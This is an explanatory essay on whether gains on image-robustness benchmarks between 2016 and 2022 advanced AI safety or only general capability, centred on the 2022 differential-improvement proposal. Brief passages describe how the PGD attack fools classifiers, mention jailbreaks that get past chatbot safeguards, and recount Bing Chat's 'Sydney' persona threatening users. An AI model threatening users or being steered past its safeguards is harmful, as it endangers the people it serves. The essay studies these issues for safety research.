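# Did robustness benchmark gains advance AI safety or general capability?

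## Robustness benchmarks and what their scores measure

A machine learning model's robustness is how well it works when its inputs differ from its training data, or when someone chooses them to make it fail. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with an agreed scoring rule. Between 2016 and 2022 they built several for image classifiers and presented much of the work as AI safety research. Scores then rose substantially. Researchers disagree about whether this made AI safer, because general capability, meaning performance on typical tasks, rose over the same years, and a more capable model may simply make fewer mistakes everywhere. In 2022 two of the benchmark builders proposed counting a gain as safety progress only if it exceeds what better general capability would bring by default.

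### Image classifiers and ImageNet

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture, assigns a probability to each category on a fixed list, and gives the most probable category as its answer. Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers using labelled pictures until the classifier's answers are usually correct.

The standard test of this skill is ImageNet. The version most used, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), has 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. The pictures came from Flickr and search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one showed the intended category. ImageNet accuracy is the share of test pictures for which a model's answer matches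 the label. The yearly contest used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a model as wrong only if the label is not among its five best guesses.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result below the human error rate, 4.94% against 5.1%, but cautioned that this did not show that machine vision beats human vision at recognising objects in general.

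Test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures and are separated from them at random. Accuracy on such pictures, known as in-distribution accuracy, cannot reveal whether a model relies on a rule that works only for that source. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such rules shortcuts and give a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer indicated category, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions of the shapes instead of their appearance.

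Their real examples follow the same pattern. One classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called a distribution shift.

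### Corrupted images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet validation images corrupted with software. It covers fifteen kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression, each at five severities. The protocol discourages training on these corruptions, so that they are new to the model.

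Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest. For a model $f$ and a corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the share of pictures that a model gets wrong at severity $s$. The average over all fifteen corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, scored 76.7, with 57 on brightness changes and 89 on the blur of frosted glass.

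ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. That is a reduction of nearly half, whereas the reduction on corrupted images was a little under a quarter. Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative score that subtracts each model's clean error, so that it counts only the extra mistakes corruption causes. They found a negligible change in this score from AlexNet to ResNet. The same test results can therefore be reported as large progress or none, depending on whether the score includes accuracy on clean images.

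Newer models do far better. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error of 19.6 for Meta's image model of the same name. However, in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary edit, such as compression and changes of brightness or contrast, and found the models generally non-robust. Their metrics measure changes in the list of numbers a model uses to represent a picture. These numbers can shift without changing the final answer, but the researchers also found losses in classification accuracy.

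### Hard photographs

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet categories. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and removed every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. They then picked clear, valid examples by hand. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 pictures, of which 8,925 remained after the filter. They narrowed these to a more varied shortlist of 1,452 and kept 80.

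DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the images in ImageNet-A, classified about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on standard ImageNet images of the same categories, and the benchmark's creators estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at roughly 90%. Many of the errors seem to come from shortcuts, such as associating hummingbirds with hummingbird feeders and shovels with snow.

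ImageNet-A consists of images selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them. ResNet-50 therefore scores close to zero by design, and a later model may gain partly by making different mistakes from ResNet-50's. The selection also keeps mislabelled images as readily as hard ones. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimated that label-error rates are 1.7 to 5.8 times higher in test sets derived from ImageNet than in ImageNet itself. When *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored models with corrected categories added to the accepted answers, the best model's accuracy on ImageNet-A changed by only 0.4 points. This is weak evidence that label errors have little effect, because the judges who supplied the corrections missed almost all the errors that the study's annotator found in ImageNet-A. Label errors matter more as scores approach the maximum, as they now do. *DINOv3* lists 86.9% on ImageNet-A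 for its own model and 89.0% for a rival, PEcore.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Most classifiers are built on the assumption that every input in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. A dog-breed classifier, for example, will name a breed for a photograph of a teapot. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that belong to none of the categories or sources in the training data, so that a person can review them or the system can switch to a cautious fallback.

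Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple detector that uses a classifier's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, to measure how familiar an input is. High confidence doesn't necessarily mean the input is familiar, since their classifier of handwritten digits averaged 91% confidence on random noise. But confidence tended to be even higher on real digits, and a detector needs only that difference to tell digits from noise.

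The usual score for a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that the detector scores a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one, so chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. Suppose three familiar photographs get confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three unfamiliar ones get 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. Pairing each familiar photograph with each unfamiliar one gives nine pairs. The 0.95 and the 0.80 each exceed all three unfamiliar scores, which puts six pairs in the right order. The 0.60 exceeds 0.50 and 0.40 but not 0.70, which adds two more. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

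AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all six would leave it at 89%. It also doesn't depend on which categories the classifier chose, so a model could in principle misclassify every familiar photograph and still have an AUROC of 100%. Measurements are needed to tell whether detection and accuracy rise together in practice.

The result also depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. Hendrycks and Gimpel reached 95% with familiar pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and unfamiliar photographs of scenes. ImageNet-O, the companion to ImageNet-A, is much harder. It consists of 2,000 pictures that belong to no ImageNet category but that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one. For example, one shows a Tyrannosaurus, while ImageNet has a category for triceratops. DenseNet-121 detected these pictures as unfamiliar at close to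 chance level.

### Deliberate perturbations

Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs chosen to make it fail. In the most studied version, the attacker may change every pixel of an image, but only by so little that a person sees the same picture. A common limit on ImageNet is 4 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used for both testing and training. The attacker has full access to the network and works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error. The attack moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and repeats. A single step reduced one digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2% on clean images to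 6.4%.

As a defence, Mądry and colleagues trained networks on pictures that PGD had already altered. In symbols, they sought network settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the network's error on picture $x$ with label $y$, and $S$ is the set of permitted changes $\delta$. The inner part finds the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the network to do as well as possible against it. On CIFAR-10 the resulting network got 87.3% of clean pictures right and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training the same design reached 95.2% on clean pictures.

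Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report ImageNet accuracy for four robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The best scored 79.7% on clean images, 63.9% under a 100-step PGD attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger standard test. The weakest scored 46.5% under PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find changes to the image that cause errors and that PGD misses.

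The score also covers only the changes the tester permits. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures on which robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two candidate categories. Seventeen other robust models matched the people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

ImageNet-C and PGD also measure different kinds of robustness, as Hendrycks and Dietterich explain. Corruption robustness is average performance on corruptions chosen without regard to the model under test. Adversarial robustness is performance against the worst change within a small size limit, which the attacker tailors to the model.

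The scores for corrupted images, hard photographs, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate perturbations have different units, and for corruption error a lower number is better. To test whether two scores are related, researchers compute both for many models and report a correlation coefficient. Pearson correlation measures how closely the results fit a straight line when each model is plotted as a point. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, −1 for a perfect falling line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the models' ranks, so it is 1 whenever the models rank in the same order on both scores, even if the relation is a curve.

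### How the tests became safety research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave much of this work its safety rationale. It lists five research problems related to accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. Four concern side effects, the gaming of objectives, human oversight and safe exploration, and the fifth is robustness to distributional shift. In the paper's running example, a cleaning robot might use harsh materials in an office because they had worked on factory floors. The goal is a model that often performs well on new data and can detect when it is performing badly.

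ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A relate to the first of these aims, and OOD detection relates to the second. Four months after the agenda appeared, Hendrycks and Gimpel cited it as a reason to care about detecting errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich presented ImageNet-C as a way to identify which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. Work on adversarial robustness had a different motivation, since none of the agenda's five problems involves an outside attacker who picks the inputs. Mądry and colleagues argued for it on security grounds, with face recognition and malware detection among their examples.

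*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) combined these strands into one agenda with four problem areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values) and external safety (protecting the systems around a model, for instance from cyberattack). Robustness covers both adversaries and rare, extreme events, such as the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Detecting unfamiliar inputs falls under monitoring. Some researchers worked on several of these projects. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both agendas, Steinhardt also worked on ImageNet-A, and Dan Hendrycks worked on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and the 2016 detection baseline.

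In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author argued for a link between misread photographs and catastrophic risk. Future AI systems may pursue goals that another AI model scores, such as a learned stand-in for human values. A powerful optimiser would then search for inputs that score well without being good, much as PGD searches for pixel changes that fool a classifier. On this argument, work on small perturbations is practice for defending the stand-in against such inputs. Research still connects distribution shift with safety more broadly. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of shift with specific safety problems and argues that methods for one can help with the other.

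The 2021 agenda also gave preference to problems where greater capability can be expected to reduce safety, or that would otherwise get harder within the decade. A test on which models improve just by becoming better classifiers fits that preference badly. Yet a classifier that copes with fog, unusual photographs, unfamiliar objects and pixels altered to fool it seems safer to put in a car than one that doesn't. If a better classifier scores higher on all four, it is unclear what researchers have learned about safety.

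## The 2022 proposal to weigh safety gains against capability gains

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed crediting only the part of a safety gain that goes beyond what capability brings by default, which they call a differential improvement. The rule applied to much of their own work, since Hendrycks had helped build many of the benchmarks in question and had co-written several papers with Mazeika on training methods that raised robustness scores.

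The 2022 proposal addressed existential risk, or x-risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. It acknowledged that many people think the probability is low, and cited single-digit percentage estimates for the next century. It warned that research done in the name of safety could speed up the arrival of much more powerful systems. It did not claim that a more accurate image classifier is dangerous.

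### Where the idea of differential progress came from

The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that nobody can reliably stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He gave the name differential technological development to the resulting policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it strengthens attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it.

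The EA Forum's *Differential progress* page describes a broader version, which covers any kind of progress that raises or lowers risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Bostrom and apply the idea within a single technology, which makes it harder to use. A government can fund vaccines without funding biological weapons, but one change in training can alter both a neural network's accuracy and its robustness. Anyone who wants to know whether safety has improved more than capability must first estimate how much of the safety gain comes with capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, uses much the same notion, the advance of safety properties relative to overall capabilities.

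Bostrom's 2002 paper recommends getting superintelligence early, arguing that we will have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it could help with other risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika start their argument from a similar view, that greater capability has mixed effects.

### Why a higher safety score may not mean less risk

A model with greater general capability can avoid more failures, and a very capable one might help people make wiser decisions. It can also do more damage if it pursues a bad goal or someone directs it maliciously. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on the old philosophical distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, in which an agent can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

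The 2022 proposal also describes capabilities externalities, in which work meant to improve a safety score raises general capability as a side effect. One of its examples is training language models on users' preferences about summaries, answers and code. The stated aim may be to teach the model human values, but users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to satisfy them can become more capable in general.

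Another example is truthfulness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika split into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A calibrated model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and an honest model asserts only what it holds to be true. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

If capability can help or harm, and work on safety can raise it, then a better safety score leaves the overall effect on risk unclear until someone measures capability as well. Their general account of risk helps to show why. They write the risk from a hazard as

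$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

and place robustness research under vulnerability and anomaly detection under exposure. Suppose a new training method cuts vulnerability by 20%, but makes the model so much more powerful that the hazard grows by 25%. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the risk is exactly what it was before, although the robustness score has improved. These percentages are invented, and Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional. They offer no estimate of how much harm extra capability does, so the argument supports measuring it without showing that it usually cancels the benefit.

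### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the rule with three models on a plot of a safety metric against general capability. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores better on safety than A and is equally capable. Model C is better than A on both measures, but its safety gain is no larger than expected from its capability gain. C therefore does not improve the balance between the two, and its effect on overall safety is less clear than B's.

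Real methods can fall in between, with capability explaining part of the gain. The numbers below are hypothetical. The safety metric is AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs, capability is ImageNet accuracy, and the default trend among ordinary models is one more AUROC point for each extra point of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC expected from the trend | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
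| A | 76 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 76 | 84 | 80 | 4 |
| C | 82 | 88 | 86 | 2 |

Model C's AUROC is 8 points higher than A's. Its accuracy is 6 points higher, so 6 of the 8 points are expected and the other 2 are differential. If C's AUROC were only 86, it would have no differential gain, like the model C in the paper's diagram. Model B has a lower AUROC than C but twice the differential gain.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give no formula, but the calculation in the table is

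$$D = (S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}) - \beta\,(G_{\text{new}} - G_{\text{old}})$$

where $S$ is the safety score, $G$ is general capability and $\beta$ is the slope of the default trend. The result is sensitive to $\beta$. With a slope of 0.5, model C's differential gain is 8 − 3 = 5, which is more than B's. With a slope of 1.5 it is 8 − 9 = −1, and C has done worse than an ordinary model of the same accuracy. B's gain is 4 whatever the slope, because its accuracy has not changed.

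### What to measure

Under the proposal, researchers should first measure how much their method improves a safety metric, such as detection AUROC or accuracy under attack. They should then measure its effect on correlates of general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or an agent's score in Atari games. They can use both results to judge whether the method shifted the balance towards safety.

The answer can depend on the choice of correlate, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Hendrycks and Mazeika list pretraining, which means training a network on a large general dataset before the task at hand, as a technique that makes models both more accurate and more robust. As evidence, they cite Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, who pretrained networks on shrunken ImageNet pictures that an attack had altered, then trained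 them briefly on CIFAR-10 pictures also altered by an attack. Compared with adversarial training from scratch, accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 57.4%, while accuracy on clean pictures barely changed, from 87.3% to 87.1%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, accuracy under attack rose from 24.3% to 33.5% and clean accuracy from 59.1% to 59.2%.

If capability is measured by clean accuracy on these datasets, the pretrained network is a model B, and nearly all of its gain is differential. But pretraining also helps models learn new tasks from very little data, and a researcher who measured that would find a capability gain. In the 2019 experiments, pretraining on unaltered pictures did not give substantial robustness to attack, so a good part of this result depended on a step designed for robustness. Robustness to wrongly labelled training pictures is a better example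 of a safety gain from an ordinary capability technique. Standard pretraining reduced the error on CIFAR-10, averaged over many levels of mislabelling, from 28.7% to 15.9%.

The paper's other example is self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by solving a task built from the data, such as working out which way up a picture should go. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) found that it improved robustness to deliberate perturbations, common corruptions and wrong training labels. It was also better than fully supervised methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data. At the time, researchers valued self-supervision mainly because it reduced the need for labels. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat it as a way to improve accuracy and use data efficiently,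 with incidental benefits for safety.

### Anomaly detection as the test case

Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection, another name for OOD detection, as their example throughout the paper. They plotted various models' ImageNet accuracy against how well each detected anomalies. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones tended to detect anomalies better. A method that only improved accuracy moved a model along this trend and left it no safer than it would have been by default. But the plot showed that a method could improve detection without substantially improving accuracy.

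This is possible because most detection research takes a finished classifier and looks for a better way to compute an anomaly score from it, as Hendrycks and a co-author explain in a companion post. The classifier still gives every picture the same label, so its accuracy cannot change, and the result is necessarily a model B. Other methods retrain the network. Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had developed with Thomas Dietterich, trains a detector on many real examples of unfamiliar inputs so that it learns to recognise new kinds. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this hardly affects general capability, though they note that anomaly detection might someday improve active learning, where a model helps to choose its training data.

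The trend also suggested that greater capability alone would leave detection far from solved. The companion posts extend the line to 100% accuracy, where the AUROC is still only about 88%. If the trend held, further progress would need methods that raise AUROC at a given accuracy. This is a straight-line extrapolation from 2022 models, and later evidence on newer detectors is a better guide to whether it holds.

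The plot is good evidence that differential progress can happen, since one method above the line is enough to show that. It is much weaker evidence about how much of the improvement in robustness scores between 2016 and 2022 was differential. It covers only one safety property, and answering the larger question would require placing the methods researchers actually published on similar plots.

### The safety-capabilities ratio

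Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the goal as a better balance between safety and general capabilities "or, so to speak," a better safety-capabilities ratio. They need the qualifier "so to speak" because a literal ratio gives strange results when the two quantities have different units and zero points.

A model with an accuracy of 82 and an AUROC of 86 is exactly on the illustrative trend, so by the paper's own rule it has made the balance neither better nor worse. Yet its ratio of AUROC to accuracy is 1.049, slightly below model A's 1.053. It is at least as reasonable to measure AUROC from 50, which is chance, and the ratio then rises from 30/76 = 0.39 for model A to 36/82 = 0.44. Whether the balance appears slightly worse or clearly better therefore depends on where the AUROC scale starts.

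A different problem with a ratio of gains is that it is undefined when accuracy doesn't change. Model C gains 8 points of AUROC and 6 of accuracy, a ratio of 1.33, which looks sensible because it is above the trend of 1. But model B, which the paper presents as the clearest improvement, gains 4 points of AUROC and none of accuracy, so computing its ratio would mean dividing by zero. It seems best to read "ratio" as a figure of speech and use the distance from the trend, which is in the units of the safety score and needs no division.

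Even that distance doesn't settle whether total risk has fallen. Model C gains 2 points of differential safety and 6 points of capability, and nobody knows how many points of detection make up for a point of accuracy. This is a good reason for the paper's second, stricter advice to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. If capability doesn't change, a researcher doesn't need to know the slope of the trend or how to weigh safety against capability. Model C meets only the looser standard. Hendrycks and Mazeika present the stricter one as a precaution and do not say that capability is bad in itself.

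Adversarial training raises the opposite difficulty, because it reduces capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika judge that it improves the balance between safety and capability, since it makes networks more robust while lowering their accuracy on clean images. In the formula above, lower accuracy reduces the expected safety score, which increases the differential gain. But they also report that most image classifiers in real use are not adversarially trained, because the method lowers accuracy, lengthens training and is inconvenient. A method can therefore score very well on this measure but protect few people, so they also treat reducing the drawbacks of safety features as a safety goal.

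### Pragmatic AI Safety and the x-risk sheets

Pragmatic AI Safety, a 2022 sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum by Hendrycks and a co-author, makes the same case to readers already worried about existential risk. It recommends working as mainstream machine learning does, by making steady progress on measurable problems, and paying attention to the incentives and safety culture of the organisations that build AI. It also makes minimal capabilities externalities a general policy, because if thousands of researchers took up safety and each raised capability a little in the process, the field would speed up development of the systems it was trying to make safe.

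In the fifth post, Hendrycks and his co-author assess, for each of a list of research areas, how far general capability helps with the problem and how far work on the problem adds to general capability. They judge that capability helps somewhat with anomaly detection, although some popular training techniques harm it, and that work on anomaly detection can easily avoid adding to general capability. A correlation between accuracy and detection across ordinary models is relevant only to the first judgement. For adversarial robustness, they think capability barely helps. They find that almost no defence for image models improves clean accuracy, but that adversarial examples written by people do seem to make text models more capable.

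Two measures of nearly the same property can also differ in how closely they follow capability. The Brier score, a common measure of probabilistic predictions, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It rewards a model for being right and for giving probabilities that match how often it is right. It therefore tracks accuracy much more closely than measures of calibration alone do, and the post advises safety researchers not to use it as their main summary of calibration.

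To spread the habit of checking, Hendrycks and Mazeika published a 15-question form, the x-risk sheet, for researchers to attach to their papers. It asks how the work improves safety more than capability, and then has the researchers argue against themselves by naming a way in which it could hasten general capabilities or existential risks. Several groups have filled it in:

- *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and steering a model's internal activity, answers that the underlying model is fixed and that the method only nudges its behaviour, so general capability does not improve in any broad way.
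- *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) answers that its authors deliberately removed all capabilities ideas from the paper.
- *The Expertise Problem* (2022) takes the other side. Its authors hoped to make learning from human feedback more capable, so that models would become better at hard-to-specify tasks such as alignment research. They called the outcome uncertain and referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the counterargument.

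The form prompts authors to think about externalities, but it accepts written arguments and does not require the two measurements the paper recommends. Authors also judge their own work, so they have an interest in a favorable result.

### Objections that the paper answers

Some research teams say they have the best motives and so must advance capabilities to stay ahead of less careful competitors. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They think that even if one could, putting more resources into safety research may reduce risk more.

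Another worry is that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy models sooner. The proposal's reply is that many companies in 2022 had no credible safety effort, and some lacked even a safety research team, so false confidence was a problem to guard against later. This reply depends on timing, and it is weaker wherever companies now cite safety results when they release a model.

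The objection most relevant to the dispute over robustness is that some long-term safety problems can be studied only with more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can already work on many neglected safety problems, and that they can let others advance capabilities and use the results later. According to the companion posts, however, there would be more reason to accept a capability gain if safety progress someday became impossible without one.

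The answer depends on the assumption that capability will advance quickly whether or not safety researchers contribute to it. But if so many people are already working on capability, one robustness paper probably adds little, and giving up a useful safety method to avoid that addition could do more harm than good. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected on similar grounds, arguing that it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities.

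## The view that robustness would have improved without safety research

Sceptics of robustness research judge it against a broader baseline than Hendrycks and Mazeika did, one that includes the work other people would have done as well as the effect of better general capability. In their view, a method can lie well above the capability trend and still make little difference if a company would have developed it a year later to sell a product.

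There are two separate arguments for this view. The commercial argument is that companies need robust products and will pay for the research themselves. The scale argument is that larger models trained with more computation will become robust without anyone working on robustness.

### Critch's 2020 assessment

In a 2020 post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten areas of AI research on how much they help with existential safety, meaning preventing risks from AI at least as bad as human extinction. Out-of-distribution robustness, the study of systems whose surroundings change after training, got 1 out of 10. Only preference learning, the study of how machines can learn what people want, scored as low. Interpretability and accountability each got 8. Critch called the scores entirely subjective.

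He gave the low score partly because he thought progress would mostly help companies deploy more AI faster. Researchers in the area also seldom think at length about society and human values, which in his opinion leaves them blind to the consequences of the technology they help build. He wanted more work like a 2018 paper on robust human organisations by Thomas Dietterich, who also co-created ImageNet-C, but noted that the paper had only eight citations.

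Critch separately scored the neglect of robustness at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and predicted 1 for 2030. These scores measure how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is necessary, not how much attention an area gets. He expected neglect to fall because of "myopic commercial incentives", since technology companies cannot roll out AI products that fail in new conditions.

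The commercial argument is therefore his reason for the neglect scores, and he justifies the 1 out of 10 for helpfulness separately. The two justifications are still connected, because if companies cannot ship without robustness, they have a reason to fund it, and any progress lets them ship sooner.

Critch also made an exception for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He thought robustness had been somewhat neglected there, but less so by 2020, partly because of the growth of AI safety. This counts against the sceptical view, since on his account safety research sped up at least one branch of the subject.

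### Does robustness research only hasten release?

Critch's worry about faster deployment depends on how companies decide when to release a product. A commenter on his post suggested that he was assuming companies release a product as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level. In that case, research would bring the release date forward without making the released product more reliable. The commenter found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by adding reliability and speed.

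Suppose a product's reliability and speed both start at 0 and gain 10 points a year, and robustness research raises the yearly gain in reliability to 15. A company that waits for a reliability of 50 releases the product after five years without the research, and after three years and four months with it. A company that waits for the two scores to total 100 also releases after five years without the research, with both scores at 50. With the research, it releases after four years, with reliability at 60 and speed at 40. The research leads both companies to release sooner, but only the second releases a more reliable product than it would have otherwise.

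Critch replied that he had more or less assumed the fixed bar, because reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that he treats it as the only factor. That seems reasonable for surgical robots and driverless cars, but less so for chatbots. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) recall in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that Microsoft launched Bing Chat with a flaw that let an alter ego called Sydney emerge and threaten users. If companies release chatbots before they are reliable, robustness research can improve the chatbots people use.

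Critch later applied similar reasoning to the whole field in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), arguing that no technical area, including AI safety, is sure to help humanity regardless of how people apply it. This broadens his concern about deployment but makes it a weaker reason to single out robustness.

### Shah's summary and reply

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that Critch's post ranks robustness and preference learning lowest primarily because companies already have a strong incentive to build robust systems that understand preferences. Critch makes this commercial argument when discussing neglect, but Shah's summary presents it as the main reason for the ranking and omits Critch's concern about researchers' blindness to social consequences.

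Shah disagreed with Critch mainly about priorities. He thought they might agree on how strong the incentives were. But Critch seemed to expect governance to be much harder than robustness or preference learning, while Shah was much more optimistic about how well society would govern AI by default. Shah had earlier estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want), assuming no special effort by people concerned with the long-term future. He said the estimate was that low mainly because of existing incentives.

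That figure is about intent alignment, not robustness, but it illustrates why safety research can still be needed when companies have a strong incentive to solve the problem. Someone can believe companies will do most of the necessary work and still think a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe justifies a good deal more work.

### Testing the commercial argument

Good evidence supports the commercial argument's starting premise, that companies want robust systems. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Ten of them, or 13%, were about robustness, more than any other topic except human feedback and mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a model's internal workings. Delaney and colleagues describe robustness work as "key to further commercializing AI systems" because it allows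 companies to use AI where mistakes have serious consequences. They also suspect that companies keep some of this work private, since publishing a defence can help attackers.

The count can't show how much of this research companies would have done for profit alone. It covers only work relevant to safety, and concern about large-scale AI risks was an important motive in the founding of all three companies. It also starts in 2022, when most of the image benchmarks already existed. There is better evidence for the earlier period. Researchers described adversarial examples in image classifiers in 2013, three years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Mądry and colleagues justified their defence on security grounds, so at least some of this research clearly didn't need a safety agenda to get started.

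*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress has been slow despite a decade of considerable effort, even on toy problems such as resisting small changes to pixels, and that language models have made the field's problems harder and less clearly defined. Critch defines neglect by comparing progress with need, so adversarial robustness could remain neglected however many people work on it. His own scores don't cover it, because he defined the robustness area he scored in terms of changing environments and did not mention attackers.

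Companies may also have little reason to adopt this kind of robustness while it lowers accuracy so much. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes this loss as a "robustness tax". In 2022, the leading method with a mathematical guarantee against small changes reached 84% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures, a level ordinary models had reached four years earlier. The best ordinary model in 2022 had 91%. A company that adopted the guaranteed method would have given up several years of progress on the kind of pictures its customers usually send.

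Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for models that resist attack, because other design choices can reduce the risk. However, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, said in remarks quoted in a University of Edinburgh article that developers won't be able to deploy models as widely as they would like while it is trivial to make them do bad things. Both views can be right, because a company can restrict who sends pictures to a factory inspection system, but a public chatbot has to accept text from anyone.

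Even where demand is strong, it may not produce as much robustness as safety requires. Users of early chatbots shared many jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* reports that these attacks are now far less likely to work for everyday users of company-hosted models, but that determined experts can still get past the defences. That may be good enough for a company worried about embarrassing screenshots, but not for stopping a skilled attacker who wants help with a biological weapon.

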